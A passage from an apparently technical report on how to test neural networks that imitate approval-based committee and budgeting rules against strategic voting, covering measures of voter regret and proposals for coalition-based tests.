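The key measure is a voter's regret, the largest gain available from any misreport. Regret is at least as large as the gain from any successful attack, but a failed attack sets no upper limit on it. Training searches for good misreports in small steps and can get stuck at a poor one. An and Du describe this problem in learned auctions, where mechanisms can appear safe during training and then fail against stronger attacks.

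A program can find one voter's regret in a small election exactly by trying every ballot. With six candidates, there are 719 alternatives to the honest ranking. With 36 projects, there are too many possible approval ballots to try them all for every voter. But a voter who approves 12 projects can hide some or all of those approvals in only 4,095 ways, so a program could check every way that voter could free ride. The result would hold only for that voter and that set of ballots.

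Coalitions are harder to test. The strategic voters in Li and colleagues' experiments share a strategy network, but each pursues their own utility, so they have no reason to sacrifice anything for a joint plan. An and Du list realistic limits on the size and knowledge of coalitions as an open problem for this kind of training.

### Tests that AV, CC and PAV networks still need

Fairstein and colleagues do not test their networks against strategic voting. Caiata and colleagues test committee rules only against axioms that a program can check on a single profile. This excludes strategyproofness, which requires comparing two profiles. The attacks by Holliday and colleagues and by Li and colleagues concern elections with one winner and no costs.

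A test of the budget networks could build on what is known about the exact rules. It would run the exact rule and the network on the same ballots and the same misreports, and record who gains under each. Any gains that occur only under the network would come from imperfect learning.

| Target rule | Costs | What voters want | Can one voter gain under the exact rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | Equal | As many approved projects as possible | No |
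| AV | Different | As many approved projects as possible | Yes |
| CC | Any | At least one approved project | No |
| CC | Any | As many approved projects as possible | Yes |
| PAV | Any | As many approved projects as possible | Yes |

The two rows marked "No" assume that ties are broken in a fixed order. They are the cleanest tests, because any successful manipulation there must come from the network or from the greedy step that turns its scores into a bundle. The CC test would work directly on the Warsaw budgets, where costs differ.

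Since a single ballot rarely matters among thousands, the test should also change ballots in groups. For example, it could remove the same popular project from a group of identical ballots, then enlarge the group until the outcome changes. It should also test adding approvals, because the voter in the bench example gains by approving more projects. A city could use the size of the smallest group that can gain to judge how much organisation an attack requires. Comparing that size with the one for the exact rule would show whether the network makes the attack easier.
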